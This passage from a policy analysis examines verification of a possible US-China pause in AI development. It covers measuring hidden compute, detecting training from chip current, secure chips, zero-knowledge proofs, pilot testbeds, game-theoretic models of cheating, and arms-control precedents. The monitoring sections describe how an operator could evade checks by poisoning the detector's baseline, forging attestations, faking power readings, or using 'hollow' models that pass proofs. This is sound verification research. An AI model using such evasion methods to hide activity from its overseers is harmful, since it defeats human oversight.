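The fall from 1.16 to 0.34 depends on knowing the clock speed, and no method of observing it is ready to use against an uncooperative operator. Without the clock speed, recomputation leaves the bound at about one. The drop to 0.071 depends on an assumption about what a cheater would compute, so that figure doesn't hold if the cheater finds useful work that takes less energy than assumed.

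Even if the 0.059 bound held for a data centre with 100,000 H100s, power readings couldn't rule out about 4.6 × 10²⁵ hidden operations over 90 days. That would exceed a training limit of 10²⁵ operations, but not one of 10²⁶. Nobody knows whether the bound would be higher or lower at that scale. Kimpson and colleagues tested individual chips, used the chips' own energy counters instead of outside meters, and give no figure for a whole facility.

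### Recognising training from a chip's current

Electrical measurements may better show what kind of work a chip is doing. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor around a cable supplying an Nvidia H200 and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. A detection program learned the patterns of permitted activity (answering requests and sitting idle) from data that included no examples of model training.

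The program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 episodes of training mixed in with permitted work, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. Earlier detectors learned from labelled examples of training, and some did much worse on disguises that weren't among those examples.

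The result depends on an honest recording of permitted work. If inspectors forget to record a permitted activity, the program will usually raise constant alarms, which at least reveals the mistake. If the operator runs training during the recording, the program can learn to treat training as permitted and raise no alarm later. Kimpson therefore wants inspectors to watch the recording being made and to test the monitor regularly with work they know is forbidden.

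An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared, so someone has to investigate it. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. That rate is unreliable because it rests on a single false alarm, but a large data centre would clearly need a far lower rate. The experiment used one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the disguises didn't adapt to the detector.

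### Secure chips and cryptographic proofs

Recomputation needs a sealed room because neither side trusts the other's hardware. Two other approaches would do without the room.

Some processors already contain a trusted execution environment, a protected area that keeps data secret even from the machine's owner and can sign a statement about which program it is running. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) points out that this method is fast but requires trust in the manufacturer. A company and its regulator may accept that, but China is much less likely to if the manufacturer is American, given Beijing's suspicions about Nvidia's H20.

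A chip could also carry a tamper-resistant meter that counts its operations. Ansari describes one design that would take up less than 1% of an H100's area, but finds no working prototype of such a meter. Development would take 18 months to four years, and enough of the new chips would be in use about four years after that. The H100 already has counters for its operations, but its designers meant them for finding faults, and the operator may be able to tamper with them through the chip's firmware.

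Zero-knowledge proofs let an operator show that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the model's weights. They rely on mathematics instead of trusted hardware, but they are slow to produce. According to Cankaya, one system needs 803 seconds on an A100 to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens, so one chip can produce about 108 proofs a day.

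Sampling makes that more feasible. In a fleet of 200,000 chips, 100 chips set aside for proofs would produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If every proof succeeded, the verifier could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.028% of the day's requests broke the rules. For a model 100 times larger, Cankaya expects each proof to require ten times as much computation, so the same assurance would take 1,000 chips. That estimate extrapolates from a trend measured on much smaller models.

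The proofs also have technical gaps. They work with whole numbers, and nobody has yet built one that efficiently reproduces an AI chip's exact rounding. Kimpson and colleagues also cite research in which a "hollow" model passed such proofs with little computation, so a valid proof may not show that the chips did all the work the operator claimed.

### The pilots of 2026

The first attempts to combine these methods on working hardware are small. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot recomputation system with network taps on a rack of H200s. The pilot compares results using a statistical test that tolerates rounding differences. This is easier than requiring an exact match, but the tolerated differences leave some room for hidden messages. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* reports that in July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked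 the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development.

Lucid Computing, a start-up, is setting up a testbed inside a government-funded research institute. Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a first version with two servers, each holding eight H100s. Lucid wants to verify where the chips are, what jobs they run and which model they have loaded. To check which model is loaded, it relies on trusted execution environments, so this version still requires trust in the manufacturers.

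The institute will attack the system using a test plan that Lucid won't see in advance. The attacks will include forging statements from the chips, faking power readings and physically tampering with the hardware. The project is due to take 18 months, and the institute and Lucid have committed to publishing failures as well as successes. Testing this system is probably more valuable than producing another design on paper, because most designs so far rely on their inventors' own judgement of what an attacker could do.

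Lucid says that its system is not ready for a treaty. It also reports that Amodo's review of the field rates the security of recomputation servers, the installation of taps, and physical security as "not on track". Attack tests of recomputation had not started.

Nobody has shown that the whole chain of recording, sampling and recomputation works in a full-sized data centre against a skilled opponent. Cankaya and colleagues have yet to test their boundary device in hardware. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits, roughly 2,600 times as much. Similar traffic filters already reach that speed, so engineers can probably close the gap. Installing thousands of devices and proving that no cable bypasses them may be harder. Lucid considers this the hardest part of moving from 16 chips to 100,000.

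## Whether a verified pause in AI development would hold

Even if every monitoring method worked, the United States and China might not keep to a pause in AI development. Monitors would have to catch cheating early enough for the other country to respond, and both governments would have to consider the monitoring worthwhile. The issue became more pressing in 2026, when people who build the most advanced models began asking for ways to slow down.

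### The proposals of 2026

On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than anyone can control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development, but didn't call for a pause. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, according to CNA's *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

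In September Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed three steps: evaluators inside each company, an agreement among companies in democracies to limit the rate of progress, and coordination with authoritarian governments where possible. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of coordination with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. One is a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, modelled on the SALT agreements. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

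The most detailed proposal is Plan A, which the research group AI Futures Project published in July in *AI 2040*. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They hold AI at the level of top human experts from 2035 and resume development in 2040. All AI research becomes public, which lets countries see what others are doing and helps dozens of companies catch up with the leaders.

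### Objections from governments and critics

Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's essay an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. The objection has some basis, because Amodei wants to keep advanced chips from China while seeking its cooperation.

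*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models when self-interest would lead two countries to pause. Losing control of AI harms both countries, whichever one builds it, and the harm can exceed the value of winning. A large advantage for the winner makes a deal harder to reach, and Trump's remark implies the largest possible advantage. Writing in The New Indian Express, the policy analyst Aditya Sinha also concludes from the model that a country that is behind stops racing when it fears catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips.

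Other critics doubt that inspections would make Plan A politically possible. Semafor's *View* compares the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside self-interest, and calls its safeguards against cheating far-out. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, adds that China's Communist Party sees AI as a way to strengthen state power. Spreading AI across many countries wouldn't stop it from concentrating power inside China.

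A slowdown could also concentrate power in a few companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doesn't trust the industry to police itself and points out that Amodei's company is winning the race. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, aren't sure that the benefits of pacing outweigh the risks of bad regulation, but still want the government to speed up work on verification. The AI Futures Project also fears concentrated power, but expects the race itself to cause it, because the race could leave a tiny group in control of the only superintelligent systems.

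Sinha's more technical objection to the speed limit is that satellites could count the missiles that SALT limited, but nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement. An agreement would have to limit something else. Amodo suggests checking that chips are only used to answer requests, that a model in use has passed agreed tests, or that training follows agreed code and data. Developers could satisfy some of these checks and still improve their systems quickly.

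### When cheating doesn't pay

Suppose a government that cheats and escapes detection gains *G* compared with keeping the agreement. If the other side catches it in time to respond, it loses *L* compared with keeping the agreement. With a probability *p* of being caught in time, cheating doesn't pay when

$$pL > (1-p)G, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{G}{G+L}$$

With invented values of 10 for *G* and 20 for *L*, *p* must exceed about 33%. If a weak response reduces *L* to 2, *p* must exceed about 83%. A stronger response can therefore make up for weaker inspections.

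The probability also depends on how long the other side has to respond. If monitors take *M* months on average to find a secret programme, and findings are equally likely at any time, their chance of finding it within *w* months is

$$p = 1 - e^{-w/M}$$

Monitors who take 12 months on average to find a programme have a 63% chance of finding it within 12 months, but only a 39% chance within six. If *G* and *L* are equal, *p* must exceed 50% to deter cheating, so these monitors deter it if they have 12 months to find the programme but not if they have six.

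### Why a pause becomes harder to enforce

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, argues that the time to respond shrinks during a pause even if both countries comply. The model works as follows:

1. One country, the leader, is six months ahead of the other, the follower. Both stop making AI more capable but continue safety research.
2. Both keep adding chips. Computing power doubles every six months, which doubles the speed of research every 12 months because extra chips bring diminishing returns.
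3. If the follower secretly restarts on the first day, it needs 12 months to catch the paused leader. This is longer than the original six-month gap because the follower has less to copy as it gets closer.
4. If it restarts later, it has more chips and catches up sooner.
5. Monitors then have to find the programme faster, which costs more. Each government pays only while its gain from the agreement exceeds the cost.

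Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it isn't caught in time and 1.0 if it is, because the other country then restarts too. Compared with pausing, a cheater therefore gains 0.7 (*G*) if it isn't caught in time and loses 1.5 (*L*) if it is, so the chance of detection must be at least 32% for the pause to hold.

The third column shows how quickly, on average, monitors must find a secret programme to reach that chance. With Gan's costs, neither country would pay for monitoring that finds one in less than 18 months on average.

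| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Longest average search that deters cheating (months) | Would both countries pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 31.3 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 26.8 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 22.5 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 18.5 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 15.0 | No |

Cooperation lasts until month 18.9, when the time a secret programme needs to catch up falls to 6.89 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, after which a secret programme could not catch up before the planned 36-month pause ends. Doubling the cost rules out cooperation from the start.

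Even when the payoffs make cooperation possible, both countries will still race if each expects the other to. A 32% chance of detection makes cheating unprofitable, but a government that cheated anyway would still have a 68% chance of escaping detection. Cutting that chance to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, more than three times what either country in the example would pay for.

### How far apart the two countries are

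Gan takes the six-month gap from the AI Futures Project's judgement. Estimates from late 2026 differ. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) gives a longer gap for hacking ability, and Trump claimed a lead of at least a year. None of these figures establishes the gap between the countries' best unreleased systems. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models an AI race in which rivals can observe a company's internal progress only after a delay.

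Computing power matters as well as the gap. Gan's follower gets 81% of its initial progress from copying the leader, and its own research is equivalent to what the leader could do with 1.7% of its computing power. By Epoch AI's figures, China has about a seventh of America's computing power, or 14%. If its research has the same share and it copies nothing, Gan's formula gives a catch-up time of

$$T = \frac{12}{\ln 2}\,\ln\!\left[1 + \sqrt{7}\,\left(1 - 2^{-L_0/12}\right)2^{-d/12}\right]$$

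where *L*₀ is the gap in months and *d* is the number of months since the pause began. The table keeps Gan's other assumptions.

| Gap at the start (months) | Catch-up time at the start (months) | Last month in which both would pay for enough monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.1 | Never |
| 6 | 9.9 | 8.0 |
| 12 | 14.6 | 17.2 |

Any copying would shorten these times. With a gap as small as Raschka's, an agreement would need cheaper monitoring from the start.

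Plan A deliberately helps other companies catch up, which could make its pause harder to sustain. If the two countries are level, a secret programme puts the cheater ahead at once, and the time the other country has to respond depends on how large a lead would be decisive. Gan finds that cooperation could last until month 12.4 if a decisive lead took 12 months of full-speed progress, but could never start if it took six. Plan A's pause lasts five years. Public research may spread power more widely, but it also removes the lead that gives one side time to react.

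### Assumed payoffs and missing costs

Gan acknowledges having no evidence for the values placed on survival and strategic control, so the dates illustrate the mechanism and don't predict how long a treaty would last. The dates depend particularly on the estimated danger of a race. In the scenario behind the model, racing carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, compared with 2.3% after a completed 36-month pause. A leader who believed those figures and caught the follower cheating would at first prefer waiting to restarting the race, so its threat to restart would not be credible. Safety research would gradually make a race less deadly, and cooperation would be possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. If the chance of catastrophe from racing were 28%, the threat would be credible immediately, but the pause would be worth so little that cooperation would end at month 0.1. Governments therefore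 have to fear a race enough to pause, but not so much that they would never restart it.

Gan's monitoring costs also leave out the secrets that inspectors might learn. In the model, cooperation fails from the start if the total cost is more than about 1.74 times the baseline, so a government that valued the lost secrets at three-quarters of its monitoring costs would refuse the deal. The model also assumes that every finding is true and public. In Iraq, the United States mistook obstruction for evidence of hidden weapons, and an AI agreement could collapse over a similar mistake.

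### What could make an agreement last longer

In Gan's model, catch-up time shrinks because computing power grows. If that growth stopped, catch-up time would stop shrinking. It would also be longer than 12 months, because the follower would gain no chips while catching up. If computing power instead doubled every three months rather than every six, cooperation would end at month 10.9. Limiting growth would also make it easier for inspectors to rule out a hidden stock.

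*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by one of the plan's co-authors, nevertheless argues for building more chips, because developers could then use safer but less efficient methods. The post calls the growing stock "dry tinder", since it would speed up a race if the deal collapsed. Plan A would therefore put new American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, within easy reach of the rival. If the deal failed, each country would destroy its own centres before the other could seize them, then fall back on a smaller agreed reserve. The plan depends on Mongolia and Canada agreeing to host the centres, and on each government destroying some of its most valuable property in a crisis. Destroying the centres would also leave any hidden chips untouched.

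Shared safety research could prolong a pause without a limit on chips. In Gan's model, an agreement that required the follower to match the leader's safety work would make the pause safer and so more valuable to both. Cooperation would then last until month 25.5 if checking the research added nothing to the cost of monitoring. Any extra cost would end cooperation sooner, and a 27% rise in the cost of monitoring would cancel the whole gain.

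Countries could also prepare their responses in advance, because a two-month delay between finding a violation and restarting development moves the last date for cooperation from month 18.9 to month 10.9. A fixed deadline for detection becomes inadequate over time. If the follower cheats at month 12, it catches up in 8.61 months, so detecting the violation after ten months would be too late, though it would have been soon enough if the follower had cheated at the start.

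Restarting development is a poor answer to a minor violation because it brings back the danger that the agreement was meant to prevent. A threat to resume the race over a few hundred undeclared chips would not be credible. An agreement could instead let inspectors seal those chips and search more sites, and reserve a restart for a secret programme that was close to catching up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* cites proposals to sustain cooperation by threatening to sabotage a violator. Sabotage might stop a secret programme without a new race, but it could start a war, especially if the finding of a violation was wrong.

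An agreement can also fail without anyone cheating. One Plan A author estimates a 50% chance that an international slowdown will break down or seriously weaken within ten years, while a co-author estimates a risk of about 20% that a covert project will overtake the deal. Both figures are personal judgements, but New START also broke down over the wider relationship between the US and Russia rather than because inspectors found a large hidden arsenal.

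Shorter pauses would reduce what a cheater could gain. In Gan's example, the follower can't catch up during a pause of less than 12 months. But if the countries renewed the pause after a year, the next term would have to be shorter than 8.61 months. Each renewal would also need new inspections, because a secret programme from the first term could otherwise continue into the second.

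## How far different values explain success and failure

The table compares the main cases. Its values column is a rough judgement of how differently the main parties treated political opposition, the press and private property.

| Case | What it covered | Could outsiders count it? | Access needed to check it | Difference in values | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Missile launchers and defences | Yes | None beyond satellites | Very large | Agreed, but left warheads uncapped |
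| Biological weapons ban, 1972 | Germs and toxins for weapons | No | Probably more than states would grant | Very large | No inspections; huge secret Soviet programme |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | One class of missile | Yes | Monitors at factory gates | Large but shrinking | Both sides gave up the missiles; collapsed in 2019 |
| Chemical weapons ban, 1993 | Toxic chemicals for weapons | Large stocks only | Visits to plants, with limits on what inspectors see | Very large | Declared stocks destroyed; Syria cheated |
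| New START, 2010 | Deployed warheads | Yes, with inspectors | 18 visits a year | Large | Inspections stopped in 2020; expired in 2026 |
| UN cyber norms, 2015 | Attacks on infrastructure and similar acts | No | Secret tools and intelligence | Very large | Agreed, but states often ignore them |
| US–China pledge, 2015 | Theft of trade secrets | Partly, from victims' networks | None in the other country | Large | Few intrusions for a time; later accusations of cheating |
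| UN cybercrime treaty, 2024 | Crimes by individuals, and sharing of evidence | No | Confidential requests for evidence | Very large | 96 signatures, three ratifications |
| Autonomous weapons talks | Weapons that choose targets | No | Software and records of strikes | Large, but within both camps | No binding rules |
| AI summit declarations | Little that is specific | No | None agreed | Very large | Many signatures, few testable promises |
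| US–China nuclear statement, 2024 | AI control of nuclear launches | No | Command systems | Large | Agreed, with no way to check |
| Proposed AI training limits | Large training runs | Chips yes, computations not reliably | Data centres | Large | No agreement |

Values differed widely in every row of the table, so that difference can't by itself explain why some agreements worked and others didn't. Whether outsiders could count what an agreement covered explains more. The clearest successes, the nuclear treaties and the destruction of chemical stockpiles, all dealt with large physical objects.

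The table contains only agreements that states with different values attempted, so it can't show how much better like-minded states would have done. Similar values are not enough to make an agreement succeed. Between the world wars, Britain refused arms inspectors partly because it didn't want France, another democracy, to learn how weak Britain was.

Different values could still obstruct an agreement by leading governments to disagree about what counts as a threat, which verification methods are acceptable, and whether governments with other values keep their word.

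### What counts as a threat

Soviet and American negotiators argued over how many missiles each side could have, but both agreed that missiles were dangerous. Governments have less common ground on cybersecurity because their values conflict over whether to treat unwelcome speech as a threat too, as Russia and China do.

Negotiators dealt with the dispute over regulating speech by leaving most speech out of the UN norms and the cybercrime treaty's list of offences. But the treaty's clause on sharing evidence of any "serious crime" revived the dispute.

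The same difference affects AI safety tests. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) describes an evaluation by CAICT, a Chinese state-linked think tank, which listed hazardous chemicals under "content security" alongside gambling and pornography. Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI focused instead on how much a model would add to what an attacker could already find on the internet. A model that repeated a textbook's account of chlorine might fail the Chinese test and pass the American one. Both governments want to prevent poisonings, though, so a joint test could apply both standards. CAICT later renamed its category "bottom lines/red lines", which suggests that the original label did not reflect a deep principle.

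The 2015 pledge on trade secrets dealt with a different conflict, over whether governments may spy to help companies. China accepted the American rule under threat of sanctions. Pressure can produce an agreement between states with different values, but the agreement may not last once the pressure ends.

### Which checks are acceptable

Authoritarian and democratic states can both resist foreign inspection, whether to defend their sovereignty or to protect private property. Soviet leaders refused foreign inspectors for decades. The United States rejected the biological weapons protocol partly to protect its companies and its biodefence work, and the American law that implements the chemical weapons ban lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security.

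States are more clearly divided over who may take part in talks. Western governments generally want to include companies and rights groups, while Russia and Iran want tighter control over them, although states in both camps have blocked outside organisations from the UN's cyber talks. The dispute has practical effects because outsiders often supply evidence that governments can't or won't publish. Private security companies, for example, produced the best public record of Chinese hacking around the time of the 2015 pledge.

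Negotiators have overcome objections to inspections when they could make the checks narrow enough, as they did for inspections at factory gates and of covered warheads. This supports Coe and Vaynman's explanation of the missile talks, which doesn't depend on what either government believed about sovereignty.

### Whether a government keeps its word

Many autocrats face people who can punish them, such as generals or senior party officials. This weakens the common argument that democracies are more reliable partners because their leaders have to face courts, a free press and voters if they break a treaty.

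Chyzh (2014) separated autocracies into types and found that the constraints that make promises credible may not be unique to democracies. Earlier research may have found a democratic advantage because it treated autocracies as too similar. Only "bossism", in which one person dominates a ruling party, seemed to lack these constraints. Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin have both concentrated power in their own hands, so findings about autocracies in general may make China and Russia look more reliable than they are.

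There is also little evidence. Schmid, Tallberg and Koliev, in *Regime Type and State Compliance in International Cooperation*, write that researchers had not systematically investigated whether autocracies comply less with international rules. This is particularly hard to study in arms control, because there are few treaties to compare and the most serious violations are secret.

The cases don't settle how far different values explain success and failure. Authoritarian and democratic governments have both abused agreements, as the Soviet biological weapons programme and the CIA's use of inspections in Iraq show. Democracies also change policy openly, as the United States did on AI agreements when Trump replaced Biden. Open withdrawal is better than secret cheating because rivals can prepare for it, but they still can't count on an American promise surviving the next election.

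In a later book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by a new leader or social unrest can also make arms control possible. States that had relied on informal understandings may sign a lightly monitored agreement as a hedge, while those that expected the other side to deceive them may take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification.

### Monitoring open and closed societies

Open societies are easier to watch. American journalists revealed their government's secret biodefence projects in 2001, while the Soviet biological weapons programme stayed hidden for well over a decade, until a scientist defected.

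Suppose journalists and employees would expose 60% of violations in an open state but only 20% in a closed one. If inspectors catch half of the rest, the total is

$$1 - 0.4 \times 0.5 = 80\%$$

in the open state and

$$1 - 0.8 \times 0.5 = 60\%$$

in the closed one. To reach 80% there too, inspectors would have to catch three-quarters of the violations that nobody else exposed. The numbers are invented, but they show why equal inspection rights, such as New START's 18 visits each, can give unequal assurance.

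Openness has its limits, since researchers still don't know where most AI chips are housed, even though most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. Some apparent secrecy is also due to a language barrier. ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues (2020), in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance*, point out that Chinese researchers usually know English, while English speakers are much less likely to understand Chinese work. They add that widely reported American figures for Chinese public spending on AI research may have been wrong by a factor of ten.

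### The case that different values prevent agreement

Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that the United States wants to preserve the existing international order and that China and Russia want to undermine it. These opposing aims, in Trachtenberg's view, make meaningful arms control impossible. An argument of this kind can run as follows:

1. A government's values shape what it wants from other countries.
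2. The United States wants to preserve the existing order, while China and Russia want to change it.
3. Governments with opposing aims have no agreement that both would prefer to unrestrained competition.
4. Even if they signed one, a government that rejects the existing order would break its promises whenever that paid.
5. Agreements between such governments are therefore either impossible or worthless.

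Premise 1 is partly true, but a state's position also shapes its aims. One would expect any country with a much smaller arsenal to refuse to join nuclear talks, as China has. Premise 2 describes much of Russian and Chinese policy reasonably well, but it leaves out the dangers that all three governments want to avoid.

The argument fails at premise 3. American and Soviet leaders each hoped that the other's system would disappear, yet both preferred some limits on missiles to none. They also didn't need to want the same thing from a treaty. *The Purposes of Arms Control* finds that successful agreements have served several purposes at once when there was no consensus on what arms control was for. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, for example, advanced disarmament, stability and national advantage during its lifetime.

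Premise 4 is often true, but it is a better argument for verification than for giving up on agreements. The Soviet Union violated the biological weapons ban on a vast scale, and that ban had no inspectors. No one has found a comparable breach of the limits on long-range missiles, which did have inspectors.

The INF Treaty eliminated a whole class of missiles while the Cold War rivalry continued. Someone who accepts the conclusion could reply that the Cold War treaties were not meaningful because they did not end that rivalry, but this definition of "meaningful" would require arms control to do more than limit weapons.

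In the talks on autonomous weapons, the United States has for years resisted binding rules alongside Russia, although its values are closer to those of Austria and Ireland, which support such rules. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues note that Britain, France and Israel also opposed a ban in 2018. Interests explain this pattern better than values do, since the main opponents want to build these weapons.

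The dates of the treaties are better evidence that values matter. The 1972 agreements had no inspectors. Intrusive inspections came with the Stockholm agreement of 1986, the INF Treaty of 1987, START I in 1991 and the chemical weapons ban in 1993, while the Soviet Union and then Russia were becoming more open. Values may therefore have more effect on how much access rivals allow than on whether they reach an agreement. Vaynman's theory could also explain these dates, because Soviet politics was unusually uncertain in those years, and these cases don't establish which explanation is right.

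New START, which Russia signed in 2010 after becoming more authoritarian, shows that inspections can continue once both sides are used to them, though not indefinitely. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* notes that the parties had already abandoned the INF Treaty, the Open Skies Treaty and a treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe before Russia suspended New START's transparency measures. Still, bad relations don't always prevent new agreements. According to War on the Rocks, arms control has been possible in both tense and calmer periods.

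### Why AI may be different from missiles

A better reply is that the Cold War treaties worked, but they limited objects. A cap on missiles did not change what Soviet newspapers could print or how American companies treated their customers. Rules on AI and information, however, can affect censorship, policing and the control of private companies. China requires AI-generated content to uphold "core socialist values", a requirement that an American government could hardly accept in a treaty. Inspectors in a data centre might also learn what citizens ask a chatbot or whom the police are looking for.

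Different values explain the disputes over information security and cybercrime well, but they matter less for AI rules that do not regulate content. The United States and China could both promise human control over nuclear launches without agreeing about censorship. A limit on the size of training runs would apply equally to censored and uncensored chatbots. The chemical weapons ban is a useful precedent because inspectors visit private factories under it in countries with very different governments.

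Even a limit on training runs would somewhat affect how countries are governed. If the Communist Party sees AI as a way to strengthen the state, the limit also restricts its power at home. American companies may see the same limit as an attack on free enterprise. Negotiators can reduce these effects with narrow rules and checks that hide users' data, but they probably can't remove them.

### Shared rules without shared reasons

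Judges with different philosophies face a version of this problem when they have to decide the same case. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, Sunstein (1995) observes that people in legal disputes can agree on a result, and on narrow reasons for it, without agreeing on fundamental principles. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more specific.

Three governments might agree that a person must confirm any nuclear launch without agreeing on why. One might believe that only humans should make such decisions, another might fear a software fault, and the third might want to keep control over its generals. They would still need to agree on what counts as confirmation.

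Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, apply the idea to AI policy. They recommend it when a disagreement looks intractable and a practical problem is urgent. They discuss two groups of researchers, one concerned with present harms such as biased algorithms and the other with more advanced future systems. Both groups could, for example, support more caution about publishing research that others might misuse, even though they fear different misuses. Extending this to rival governments is a much bigger step because, unlike researchers, they may need inspectors or an army to protect themselves from one another.

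The philosopher John Rawls described a related idea, the overlapping consensus, in which people with different moral or religious views support the same principles for their own reasons. This requires more than a bargain, because each side has to think the principles are right, not just useful. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues apply the idea to AI cooperation between East Asia and the West. They cite the argument that Buddhist and Western traditions can support the same human rights despite differing over the importance of the individual.

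They also argue that misunderstanding obstructs cooperation more than people suppose. Several scholars describe China's social credit system as a collection of separate systems, though Western accounts often describe it as a single score for each of the country's 1.4 billion citizens. In November 2019 China banned 100 apps for failing to protect users' privacy. These examples correct an oversimplified picture of China, but they mostly concern what companies do with data, and Western critics worry at least as much about what the Chinese state does with it. Siddiqui and colleagues later compared American and Chinese documents and found weak overlap on only one major risk, privacy.

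Critics of overlapping consensus say that norms with several justifications may require little or fail to last. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues reply that a norm is more robust when several traditions support it independently. That is convincing if each tradition supports the same conduct, but governments can endorse "privacy" or "fairness" and mean different things. *Lost in Translation* (2026) reports that many participants thought AI ethics frameworks often don't work in other contexts because they rest on one culture's assumptions about harm and fairness. Sunstein's advice to be more specific therefore seems safer for treaties than a search for shared principles.

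The Cold War treaties suggest that rivals can cooperate without the moral consensus Rawls wanted. The United States and the Soviet Union had self-interested reasons to limit missiles, and neither had to find the other's reasons morally acceptable. An agreement based on self-interest is less secure than one based on moral consensus, but inspections can partly make up for this.

### Topics on which rivals could work together

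Siddiqui and colleagues looked for common ground in 44 policy and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, collected in April 2024. They read the documents in the original languages, sorted 430 passages by subject and rated how far the two countries agreed.

| Overlap | Risks | Ways to govern AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users, poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety, consulting many groups |
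| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities, bias, weak cybersecurity and others | Outside audits, licensing, tests of models and others |
| Weak | Privacy | Legal liability, disclosure of information and others |

The strong overlaps are mostly on subjects that few governments would dispute. There is only moderate overlap on dangerous capabilities, the subject most relevant to a treaty. A Chinese draft standard mentioned the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons, but a later draft left it out. The American side of the comparison is also out of date, because it relied heavily on Biden's executive order, which Trump rescinded. Priorities can change quickly in both countries, so differences between documents do not always reflect different values.

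Scientists have gone further than their governments. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes a joint statement from a series of dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists, who warn of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". The signatories can't commit their governments, but their statement shows that experts from the two countries can describe the danger in the same words.

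*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) compares four areas to find where cooperation would be least dangerous. Joint safety research could make AI more powerful everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose secrets or create opportunities for sabotage.

| Area | Example | One of the risks | How suitable for rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
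| Verification | Ways to prove how much computing a training run used | A partner hides a back door that lets it fake compliance | More suitable |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | A state shapes the standard to favour its own companies | More suitable |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing centre for safety research | A partner uses the chips for something harmful | Less suitable |
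| Evaluations | Tests for dangerous abilities | Ways of drawing out a model's full ability help a rival improve its own | Less suitable |

By this ranking, the United States and China might do better to start by defining an AI incident than with Scott Bessent's proposal to exchange methods for testing advanced models. Their new communication channel still lacks such a definition. But Bucknall and colleagues compare only the risks of cooperation, not the benefits, so the safer topics could turn out to be less useful. All four of their risks concern power and security, and could arise even between partners with the same values.

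Enemies have cooperated on technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Hatz describes research by Jeffrey Ding, who found that more complex safety technology requires closer cooperation and more trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information. Many AI safety methods are probably closer to the complex kind.

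### When vague wording postpones the dispute

Stix and Maas acknowledge that an incompletely theorised agreement may settle on principles too broad to guide action. The parties then appear to agree, stop arguing, and discover their disagreement when somebody acts. A Hoover Institution essay on American and Chinese cyber norms similarly distinguishes a norm from an agreed text. The United States and China both accept a text against damaging critical infrastructure, but it doesn't settle whether a state may keep hidden access to another's power grid in peacetime.

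An agreement can safely omit the parties' reasons, but leaving their obligations undefined is riskier. The INF Treaty precisely defined the missiles Washington and Moscow had to give up, without requiring them to agree on why. The Moscow Treaty didn't define a warhead, and a promise to involve humans in "major military actions" has the same weakness.

Defenders of vague wording can answer that it keeps governments talking until they are ready for stricter terms. This sometimes works. The experts on autonomous weapons, for example, agreed on a description of the weapons after years without one. But delay can also become permanent. Negotiators left verification out of the 1972 biological weapons ban, and its member states are still arguing about verification today.

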